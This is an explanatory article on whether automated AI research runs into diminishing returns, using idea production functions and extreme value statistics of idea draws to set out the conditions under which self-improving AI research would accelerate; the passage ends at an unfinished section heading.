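# Whether automated AI research runs into a shrinking pool of easy discoveries

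## How research effort becomes progress, and what changes when AI does the research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems: proposing changes to models and training methods, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Companies already hand over a growing part of it. At Anthropic, by the company's own count, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

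If AI takes over all of this work, better software will let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who will then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose the workforce doubles. Progress still slows if the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work, but it speeds up if that improvement takes only one and a half times as much. Growth economists had an equation for this trade-off long before there were AI researchers.

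### The intelligence explosion as a question about returns

The idea that such a process might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't specify how large each improvement would be. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving but level off at about 21% better than the first.

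In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's claim as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first human-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. A k below 1 corresponds to an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy improvements soon run out and each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky left the shape of the returns an open problem and asked for formal curves that historical evidence could contradict.

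### The idea production function

Growth economics offers one such curve. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because many earlier models had growth speeding up as research expanded, which the records of industrialised countries did not bear out. Economists call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the frontier, the quality of the best method found so far. For AI software, efficiency is a convenient measure of A. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A has doubled. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, E is research labour, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c A^(−β) E^λ, which is easier to work with because people usually count software progress in doublings.

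The exponent β measures idea difficulty. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so it stays the same if β is 0 and halves if β is 1. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that if β is above 1, the absolute gains from a given effort shrink as well as the percentage gains. Taking λ as 1, he puts β at about 3 for the US economy and about 0.2 for the density of computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research productivity, the proportional improvement in A per unit of effort, falls over time in virtually every field they examined.

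The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the economists' nicknames "stepping on toes" for the effect of λ and "fishing out" for the effect of β.

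Both effects make extra research less rewarding, but they respond differently to time. Suppose one team has 100 researchers working for one year and another has 10 working for ten years, so both put in 100 researcher-years. If β is 0 and λ is 0.5, the smaller team gets about three times as much done, because its members crowd each other less. Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the effect of β, because once A has doubled, the next doubling is harder whether the last one took a month or a decade.

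The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) follow Bloom and colleagues in calling r the returns to research effort, and explain how to estimate it from a history of steady growth. If research labour grows at a constant rate for long enough, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate. With r at 0.5, a workforce that grows by 10% a year sustains improvements of about 5% a year. For automation, the more important form of this result is that labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of A to keep A's growth rate from falling. At r = 0.5, labour must quadruple each time A doubles.

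### Closing the loop

While humans do the research, research effort (E) depends on hiring and budgets, but after full automation it depends on the efficiency of the software (A). In the simplest version, which Ord sets out, total AI labour is the computing power devoted to research multiplied by software efficiency. If computing power is fixed, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

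This applies most clearly when A measures how efficiently a model runs. Most data on AI progress concern how efficiently models are trained, and a training improvement yields a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues still set E proportional to A in that case, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

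Put A in place of E, let c absorb the constant of proportionality, and the growth rate becomes

c A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1), falls if β is larger (r below 1), and stays constant if they are equal (r = 1), because the exponent λ − β is then zero. The threshold is 1 because each doubling of A doubles the workforce, while keeping the growth rate constant requires the workforce to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which equals 2 only when r is 1. The comparison with the nuclear pile is loose here, because the reaction in a pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, whereas a research loop with r above 1 grows faster than any exponential.

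A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with computing hardware and human labour fixed. In this model, it requires r above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops that run through other areas of technology and through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. The combined strength of all the loops, including the software loop, then has to overcome diminishing returns.

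Making E proportional to A is an assumption. A more general form is E = A^m, where m is the labour exponent, which most models set to 1. The growth rate is then c A^(mλ−β), and the threshold for r is 1/m instead of 1. Chan and colleagues suggest that m could be higher than 1 because a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, so a gain in capability could be worth more than the same gain in headcount. If m were 2, r would only need to be just over 0.5. Bottlenecks have the opposite effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how improvements in AI could raise the rate of progress less and less if experiments are short of computing power or if some research tasks still need people.

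### Three examples

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers, then four and eight after further doublings. The researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1. The cases differ only in how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. The table extends Forethought's arithmetic to a fourth doubling and adds the value of r that each case implies.

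| | r = 0.63 | r = 1 | r = 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Papers needed | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 |
| Researchers at work | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Months per doubling | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |
| Months to a 16-fold improvement | 16.25 | 8 | 5.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in every column, including the one where progress accelerates, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. They would prevent one only if they were steep enough to outweigh a workforce that doubles each time.

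The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so the gap between the exponents matters as well as their ratio. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7 and no duplication, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If λ falls to 0.5 and r stays at 0.7, each takes about 16% longer. For a given r, heavier duplication makes both a slowdown and an acceleration more gradual.

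If the right-hand column continued indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to eight months, and A would then be infinite. That is an artefact of treating the feedback as instantaneous. Ord considers what happens when each cycle takes some "generation time" to design, train and deploy a successor. In that case, A can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If the generation time has a floor, A can still outgrow every exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

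### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Discussions of AI speeding up AI tend to use the same name for three different situations. Progress is faster if its growth rate is higher than it used to be. It is exponential if the growth rate is constant, whatever its level. It is accelerating only if the growth rate keeps rising. If software efficiency doubled every six months last year and doubles every two months from now on, progress has become faster and is now exponential, but it is not accelerating.

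Full automation would probably begin with a jump in speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. Such companies now employ thousands. Take a thousandfold rise in research labour, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, so that r is 0.5. The growth rate goes up about 32 times overnight. If the workforce then stays at its new size, the growth rate halves with every doubling of A, and after five doublings the whole gain in speed is gone. If the workforce grows with A, the gain lasts for ten doublings instead of five. It still goes. (Nobody has seen a jump of this size, and Chan and colleagues caution that the equation's track record comes from growth rates of a few percent a year.)

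Progress can be very fast even in a fizzle. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in a bit under a year. That could look like an explosion, but it doesn't meet the definition above because each doubling takes longer than the last.

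Speed is therefore poor evidence about which side of the threshold a research system is on. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, more money, computing power or human effort makes everything happen sooner without changing whether improvements amplify or die out, and a system can cross into amplification before anyone could tell it apart from an ordinary speed-up. Similarly, in the idea production function, a larger c speeds up progress without changing λ − β.

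### The constant β

In all of these examples β is fixed, so each doubling of A raises the difficulty by the same factor. That can't hold forever, because software on a given set of chips must eventually run into physical limits, and Chan and colleagues accept that r will fall below 1 for this reason. It may not hold for long either. Cunningham and colleagues let their version of these exponents vary, and they note that acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration later.

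Economists adopted the constant exponent largely because it is simple and because it suits cases where research effort and technology both grow steadily. Neither is a reason to expect a constant exponent for AI software at levels of A that no one has reached. Whether β stays constant there depends on how many methods exist that beat the present best, and how quickly they become scarcer as the best improves. β can stay constant if they become scarcer at a constant proportional rate, but if that rate increases as research advances, β rises, and r can start well above 1 and fall below it while the number of AI researchers is still growing.

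## Ideas as random draws from a distribution

Economists model this scarcity by treating research as sampling. Each idea that someone tries is a draw, and its quality is a random value from the distribution of all possible ideas. After K draws, the frontier A is the quality of the best idea found so far, since people use the best method available. Progress depends mainly on the upper tail of the distribution, which gives the probability P(x) that a single draw exceeds a quality x. If P(A) is 0.001, then on average only one in 1,000 new ideas improves on what people already use.

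### Kortum's model

Much of the later work starts from Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold over four decades while the number of patents a year and the growth rate of productivity had stayed roughly constant. Under the growth models that Jones's equation was meant to replace, both patenting and productivity growth should also have risen about sixfold.

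An earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), describes the mechanism. The economy has a very large number of products, so luck averages out. Researchers have ideas at a constant average rate. Each idea concerns a product picked at random, and its quality is drawn from a fixed distribution. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. Techniques stay available once found, so the best known technique for each product never gets worse. The pool of undiscovered techniques doesn't improve, so as the best known techniques get better, a growing share of new ideas falls short of them.

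In this model, patenting stays flat because the growth of the workforce offsets the fall in each researcher's chance of success. Researchers carry on despite the worsening odds because a patent is worth more in a bigger economy. A rival explanation was that inventors had begun to patent a smaller share of what they found. Kortum thought the surveys of research managers were evidence against this, though he wanted more evidence before dismissing it. For simplicity, he also left out any effect of one discovery on the chances of the next, but he said he had no prior belief that such spillovers were unimportant.

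### The chance of a new record

The explanation of flat patenting doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Take 1,000 independent draws in the order they were made. Any one of them is as likely as any other to be the best, so the chance that the last one is the best is 1 in 1,000. In general the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, as Sabhapandit (2019) shows in *Extremes and Records* for every continuous distribution. (Continuity is there to rule out ties.)

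The expected number of records in K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is close to ln K + 0.58. That comes to about 7.5 records in the first thousand draws, 14.4 in the first million and 21.3 in the first billion. On average, the first thousand draws therefore produce more records than the 999 million draws between the millionth and the billionth. Doubling the number of draws always gives an even chance of at least one new record.

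The rate of patenting depends on the proportional growth of K. New draws arrive at a rate dK/dt and a fraction 1/K of them succeed, so each product gains patents at a rate of (dK/dt)/K. If the number of researchers grows by 3.6% a year, K eventually grows at the same rate, and each product then receives about 0.036 patents a year, even as the workforce grows sixfold or a hundredfold.

The 1/n argument treats the earlier draws as unknown. But a researcher who has made K draws knows how good the best one is, and it may be unusually high or low for that many attempts. For this case, Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, multiplies K by P(A), the chance that the next draw beats the current record. He proves that as K grows, the distribution of this product approaches the same limit whatever distribution the ideas come from.

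The proof is short. A single draw fails to exceed x with probability 1 − P(x), so K independent draws all fail with probability (1 − P(x))^K. That is also the probability that the best of them, A, is no higher than x. Now pick any number m between 0 and K, and choose x so that P(x) = m/K. Because P falls as quality rises, A is at or below this x exactly when P(A) is at or above m/K, or in other words when K·P(A) is at least m. Therefore

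Probability that K·P(A) ≥ m = (1 − m/K)^K

and as K grows, the right-hand side approaches e^(−m). The distribution of ideas has dropped out. What remains is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so P(A) is about 1/K, give or take some luck. After a million draws, the chance that the next one sets a record averages one in a million, and nine times out of ten it lies between one in 20 million and three in a million.

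Jones explains in his slides on the theorem why the shape of the distribution drops out. Each idea can be described by the share of all possible ideas that are better than it. For any continuous distribution of quality, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best idea has the smallest share. The share for the best of K ideas is therefore the smallest of K random numbers between 0 and 1, which is typically about 1/K. This means the pool of record-beating ideas shrinks equally fast for all these distributions, and the tail determines only how much better than the record the remaining ideas are.

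This reasoning assumes that draws are independent, but someone who has just tried one variant of a method will often try a similar one next. If the resemblance between draws is weak, it makes little difference to the results. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to cut the sequence into blocks about as long as the resemblance lasts and keep only the best draw from each. These best draws are close to independent, so the theory applies to them.

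Strong dependence between draws can make records much more common. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step that is as likely to go up as down, and the chance that the nth step reaches a new high is about 1/√(πn). After 1,000 steps that is 1.8%, compared with 0.1% for independent draws. If every research project started from wherever the last one ended, records would become rare much more slowly than in Kortum's model, where each draw is a whole new technique, independent of the one before.

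### How far the best draw rises

Since P(A) is about 1/K, solving P(x) = 1/K for x gives an estimate of the frontier after K draws. Pruszczyk and Schehr call this the typical value. The actual best varies by chance, and by Jones's theorem it exceeds the typical value about 63% of the time.

The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, where the probability that an idea's quality exceeds x is P(x) = x^(−α) for any x above 1. If α is 3, ideas that are twice as good are eight times rarer, whether quality goes from 2 to 4 or from 200 to 400. The best of K draws is typically about where P(x) = 1/K, which gives x = K^(1/α). With α at 3, a thousand times as many draws therefore make the best one about ten times better. A larger α means a thinner tail and a smaller improvement.

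The quality of ideas has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed, which tends to happen when quality is the product of many independent factors. The best of K draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln K), so if the logarithm of quality has standard deviation σ, the best of K ideas has a quality of roughly exp(σ√(2 ln K)). This grows more slowly than any power of K but faster than any power of ln K.

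That formula is a poor guide to actual numbers. With σ at 1 it gives 41 for a thousand draws, where the exact typical value is 22, and 625 for a billion draws, where the exact value is 403. The square root leaves out a correction of about ln(ln K)/(2√(2 ln K)) and some smaller terms, as the derivation in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) makes clear. The correction fades very slowly, and taking the exponential magnifies it. (Jones's own table has exp(√(ln K)), without the √2 or the σ. At a billion draws this comes to only 95.)

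With an exponential distribution, P(x) = e^(−x), and the typical best of K draws is ln K, so each thousandfold increase in the number of draws adds 6.9 to the best one. The normal distribution has a thinner tail, so its best draw rises only with the square root of ln K. Economists usually call both distributions thin-tailed. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has an even thinner tail, and its best draw rises with ln(ln K).

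A bounded distribution has a ceiling that no draw can exceed. The simplest is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where P(x) = 1 − x and the typical best is 1 − 1/K. A thousand times as many draws therefore make the gap between the typical best and the ceiling a thousand times smaller. In other bounded distributions, how fast the gap shrinks depends on how thinly ideas are spread just below the ceiling. If P(x) is proportional to the cube of x's distance from the ceiling, a thousand times as many draws make the gap only ten times smaller.

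The log-Pareto distribution, in which the logarithm of quality has a Pareto tail, is at the opposite extreme. P(x) is (ln x)^(−α), and the typical best draw is exp(K^(1/α)), which grows faster than any power of K. Kortum had concluded that no fixed distribution could turn a constant number of draws per year into exponential growth, as an influential model by the economist Paul Romer would require. Jones found that a log-Pareto tail with α = 1 does. Kortum had missed it because he used classical extreme value theory, which excludes the log-Pareto because it covers only distributions whose best draw, once shifted and rescaled, converges to a stable distribution as K grows. Jones offers the log-Pareto as an illustration of the technique. As a model of the economy, it would imply far more inequality in firm sizes than there is.

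The table gives the quality that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K.

| Distribution | Typical best of K draws | K = 1,000 | K = 1 million | K = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, α = 3 | exp(K^(1/3)) | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.0 × 10^434 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | K^(1/3) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | roughly exp(√(2 ln K)) | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Exponential | ln K | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
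| Normal | roughly √(2 ln K) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Uniform | 1 − 1/K | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |

Each distribution has its own scale, so only the rows' growth from left to right is comparable, not their levels. Each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the Pareto figure by 10, while the lognormal figure grows by a factor of 5.3 and then 3.5, and the exponential figure by 2 and then 1.5. On the scales used here, the lognormal row starts well above the Pareto row and doesn't fall behind until about three million draws, so a pool with a thinner tail can look richer for a long time.

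Which row applies also depends on how one measures quality. Suppose that software efficiency, counted in doublings, has an exponential tail, with each further doubling one-eighth as likely as the last. The same ideas, measured by efficiency itself, have a Pareto tail with α = 3. A thin tail in doublings therefore doesn't mean that progress must fade, because doublings measure the logarithm of efficiency. When A stands for software efficiency, the relevant tail is that of efficiency itself.

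### Which tails give lasting growth

Suppose the number of draws grows exponentially, as it eventually does if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate. How fast the frontier grows then depends on the tail elasticity, which is the percentage fall in the chance of beating a given quality when that quality rises by 1%. Because P(A) stays close to 1/K, a 1% rise in K has to go with a 1% fall in P(A). If the tail elasticity is 3, a rise of a third of a percent in A is enough to bring that about. So

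growth rate of A = growth rate of K ÷ tail elasticity at A

For a Pareto distribution, the tail elasticity is α at every quality, so the frontier grows at a constant rate as long as the number of draws does. For the lognormal distribution in the table, the elasticity rises from 3.4 at the typical best of a thousand draws to 4.9 at a million and 6.2 at a billion. For the exponential distribution, it equals x, so it doubles when the frontier doubles. For a bounded distribution, it goes to infinity as the frontier nears the ceiling. The log-Pareto is the only one of these distributions whose elasticity falls, and it falls towards zero.

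The next table shows what this means if K grows by 10% a year. At that rate, moving from one column to the next takes about 70 years.

| Annual growth of the frontier | K = 1,000 | K = 1 million | K = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, α = 3 | 33% | 333% | 3,333% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Exponential | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Uniform | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.00000001% |

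Only the Pareto distribution sustains constant exponential growth here. With exponential draws, the frontier rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. Lognormal draws fall in between: growth keeps slowing, but so gradually that a few decades of noisy data might not reveal it. Jones calculates that keeping growth constant with lognormal draws would require ln K to rise with the square of time, so the growth rate of K, the number of draws, would have to keep rising.

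Kortum derived the Pareto distribution by asking when constant patenting would produce constant productivity growth. If patents arrive at a steady rate, the average patent must be the same percentage improvement now as a century ago. He therefore required the ratio of a new record to the one it replaces to have the same distribution wherever the frontier is. Let P(x) be the chance that a draw beats x, and let the lowest possible quality be 1, so that P(1) = 1. The chance that a draw which beats x also beats xy is P(xy)/P(x). If this must equal P(y) for every x, then P(xy) = P(x)·P(y). The only continuous, decreasing functions that satisfy this equation are powers, x^(−α), which give the Pareto distributions. The condition has to hold only in the upper tail, because the frontier soon moves past lower qualities.

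The distributions also differ in how much a new record improves on the old one. With a Pareto tail and α at 3, a new record is 50% higher on average, however high the old one was. With a lognormal distribution, the average gain is 37% when the old record is the typical best of a thousand draws, 24% at a million and 19% at a billion. With an exponential distribution, the average gain is always 1 unit, which is 14% at a thousand draws and 5% at a billion. With a uniform distribution, a new record on average halves the distance left to the ceiling. Records become rarer at the same pace in all these cases, so growth differs only because the gain per record differs.

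Pareto draws also lead back to the idea production function. When P(x) = x^(−α), K is roughly A^α, so the growth rate of K is the rate of new draws divided by A^α. If research labour E produces new draws at a rate proportional to E^λ, dividing by the tail elasticity gives

dA/dt = c A^(1−α) E^λ

which is the equation of the previous section with α in place of β. Idea difficulty has turned out to be the tail exponent, and a constant β is what one gets from sampling a fixed pool with a Pareto tail. The other distributions give a β that changes as the frontier moves: it climbs without limit for lognormal, exponential and bounded pools, and falls towards zero for the log-Pareto. That would matter a great deal if AI systems made the draws and their number depended on A.

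Under this reading, some measured values of β are easier to believe than others. Jones's figure of about 3 for the American economy means that ideas become eight times rarer with each doubling of quality. His figure of about 0.2 for the density of computer chips would require a tail so thick that doubling the number of draws typically multiplies the quality of the best idea by 32. A fixed pool like that is hard to imagine, so chip research probably does something other than sample independently from one pool.

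Kortum's own estimates of α varied widely. Between 1957 and 1989, the number of research scientists and engineers in American industry grew by 3.6% a year, and productivity by 1.3% to 2%, depending on the measure. If research caused all of the productivity growth, α lies between 1.8 and 2.8. But statistical studies of research and productivity implied an α of at least 10, in which case research accounts for less than 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year. A lower α, which means a thicker tail, also makes research more attractive, and at 2.8 the model predicted that the economy would devote at least four times as large a share of its resources to research as it actually did. Kortum suggested that industrial research might explain little of productivity growth, or that imitators might take much of the reward that his model assigns to inventors.

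### Whether ideas have a Pareto tail

Jones allows that the distribution of ideas may have a Pareto tail, but he is uncomfortable assuming one. Economists normally explain the Pareto distributions of city sizes, firm sizes, incomes and wealth as results of growth. For instance, a city or a fortune that grows exponentially for a random length of time ends up with a Pareto-distributed size. Kortum's model instead assumes a Pareto distribution and derives exponential growth from it. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

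Kortum could answer that he inferred the Pareto tail from the data, since no other tail fits constant growth. But that inference also depends on the model's assumptions of a fixed pool, independent draws and a number of draws that grows exponentially. Jones drops the last assumption and shows that thin tails are enough for exponential growth if new ideas are combinations of old ones and the number of combinations grows faster than exponentially.

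Economists have nonetheless kept using the assumption. Jones himself relied on it in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2004), which uses Pareto-distributed ideas to explain the form of the equation economists use for a whole economy's output. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which novices learn from experts, and growth continues indefinitely only if the distribution of the first experts' skills has a fat tail. Ide grants that this may look like a strong assumption, but defends it as shorthand for people of limited skill drawing ideas from an unlimited, fat-tailed pool.

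Kortum set out to explain, among other facts, why the number of patents stayed roughly constant, but that number has since risen. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019, when the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that an increase of that size should have raised economic growth about eightfold in Kortum's model, but no such increase in growth occurred. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise in patents but probably not all of it, because a separate count of "breakthrough" patents, identified from their text as novel and influential, increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. If the flow of new records is rising while growth is not, each record must on average be a smaller improvement on the last, which suggests that the distribution of ideas has a thinner tail than the Pareto.

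Direct evidence on the tail is mixed. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) cites a study by the economist F. M. Scherer of roughly 800 high-value patents. A lognormal distribution came closest to fitting their values, and tests on the whole sample strongly rejected a power law, the form a Pareto tail takes. But the values of new drugs were compatible with a power law with an exponent of about two-thirds, which has a tail so thick that the mean is infinite. Both sets of figures measure financial value, which tracks quality imperfectly because a drug only slightly better than its rivals can take most of the market.

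Samples of this size are also too small to show much about the part of the tail that matters for long-run growth. On average, 800 ideas include less than one from the top thousandth. Between a thousand and a billion draws, the typical best draws from the Pareto and lognormal pools in the first table never differ by more than a factor of about two and a half, and a modest change to α or σ would bring them closer over much of that range. At a trillion draws, the typical best is 10,000 in the Pareto pool and about 1,100 in the lognormal one.

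## When progress accelerates if AI makes the draws

The analysis so far has assumed that the number of draws grows at a rate set from outside, such as 10% a year. If AI systems do the research, that rate depends on the frontier itself. Progress then accelerates only if the growing workforce more than makes up for the falling chance that a draw beats the record, which depends on the distribution.

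### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that research labour E produces draws at a rate of c E^λ, and that E = A^m. Draws then arrive at a rate of c A^(λm). By the theorem of Jones, the chance P(A) that the next draw beats the record is about 1/K. Treat that as exact for now, which leaves luck out. The proportional growth rate of K is the rate of new draws divided by K, which is c A^(λm) P(A). Dividing by the tail elasticity converts growth in the number of draws into growth of the frontier, as before:

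growth rate of A = c A^(λm) P(A) ÷ tail elasticity at A

Now let A rise by 1%. The first factor, which represents the workforce, rises by λm percent. P(A) falls by a percentage equal to the tail elasticity. If the tail elasticity has itself gone up, dividing by it lowers the growth rate a little more. The percentage by which the tail elasticity rises when A rises by 1% is the elasticity of an elasticity, for which Jones tentatively offers the name "superelasticity". Therefore

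progress accelerates while λm > tail elasticity + superelasticity

with both terms measured at the current frontier. Jones doesn't consider draws whose number depends on A, so this condition is not in Jones's paper. It is derived here from the theorem.

The tail elasticity on the right-hand side reflects how quickly records become rarer, and the superelasticity reflects how quickly the gain from each record shrinks. Their sum is idea difficulty, β. With research labour fixed, the growth rate is c E^λ P(A) divided by the tail elasticity. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate therefore falls by a percentage equal to the sum of the two elasticities. In the idea production function that percentage is the constant β, whereas here it can change as research advances. The condition is therefore still λm > β, but β must be calculated from the distribution at the point research has reached.

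When λm is 1, the growth rate of A is c divided by the number of extra draws it takes to raise the frontier by one unit, so progress accelerates if each further unit of quality takes fewer draws than the last. In a Pareto pool with α = 3, reaching a quality of 10 takes about 1,000 draws, 11 takes 1,331 and 12 takes 1,728, so each unit takes more extra draws than the last and progress slows. With α = 0.5, reaching 100 takes 10 draws, 200 takes about 14 and 300 about 17, so each further hundred takes fewer extra draws and progress speeds up.

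### What each distribution implies

In a Pareto pool the superelasticity is zero, so β equals α, as before. Progress accelerates only if λm exceeds α, and then continues to accelerate for as long as the tail lasts. If λ and m are both 1, α must be below 1 for progress to accelerate. An α below 1 means a much thicker tail than in the American economy as a whole, where Jones's figure implies an α of about 3.

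Intermediate cases exist even at the threshold. Ord points out that if dA/dt is proportional to A ln A, then A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. If λm = 1, a pool where P(x) is (ln x)/x, a tail only slightly thicker than a Pareto tail with α = 1, would produce very nearly this path. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, though he thinks duplication or harder ideas could easily move a system out of this narrow range.

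With a lognormal pool, β rises as the frontier advances, so any acceleration is temporary. β is (2h − z)/σ, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of A exceeds its median, and h is the standard normal density at z divided by the probability of exceeding z. If λm is 1, acceleration never begins when σ is below about 1.5, ends after about 100 draws when σ is 3, and ends after about 140 million draws when σ is 6. The number of draws depends only on the product of λm and σ, so doubling λm postpones the end as much as doubling σ does.

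These distributions are very wide. A σ of 3 means that an idea one standard deviation above the median is 20 times as good as the median idea, and a σ of 6 makes it 400 times as good. With the narrower lognormal pool from the earlier tables, where σ is 1, progress accelerates after a thousand draws only if λm is above 3.6, and after a million only if λm is above 5.1.

An exponential pool is even less promising. If the frontier A is measured in multiples of the average idea's quality, β is A + 1, so progress never accelerates when λm is 1. If λm were 3, progress would accelerate only until the frontier reached twice the average quality, which takes about seven draws.

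In any bounded pool, acceleration must end before quality reaches the ceiling, because the workforce can't grow beyond the size that the best possible software allows, while the chance of a new record keeps falling towards zero. The uniform distribution is an extreme case because its ideas are not at all scarce until just below the ceiling. Two draws are typically enough to reach half of the possible quality, and with λm at 3, acceleration ends there. Acceleration can go much further in bounded pools with a thicker tail, as the truncated Pareto distribution below illustrates.

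With a log-Pareto pool, progress always accelerates eventually. The pool's tail elasticity falls as A rises, so its superelasticity is negative, and β is (α − 1)/ln A. If α is 3, acceleration starts after eight draws when λm is 1 and after 8,000 when λm is 0.1.

The next table shows how the growth rate changes over time when λ and m are both 1. Each case starts after a thousand draws, with c set so that A initially doubles once a year. The entries are doublings per year.

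| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, α = 3 | 1 | 2.3 | infinite after 1.8 years | | |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.3 | infinite after 2.9 years | |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal, σ = 6 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
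| Uniform | 1 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

(The infinities come from instantaneous feedback, and a minimum generation time would remove them.)

In the wide lognormal row, the first two years are hard to tell from a Pareto pool with a permanent acceleration. After four years and seven months, growth peaks at about 22 doublings a year, and after nine years it is back to one a year. By then A has doubled 44 times, with half of those doublings coming after the peak. A temporary acceleration can therefore carry the frontier a very long way.

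In the two rows below it, growth fades more slowly throughout these ten years for the lognormal pool with σ = 3 than for the Pareto pool with α = 3, even though the lognormal pool has a thinner tail in the long run. Its β starts at about 1.2, compared with 3 for the Pareto pool, and takes a long time to reach that level.

### Whether an infinite mean is absurd

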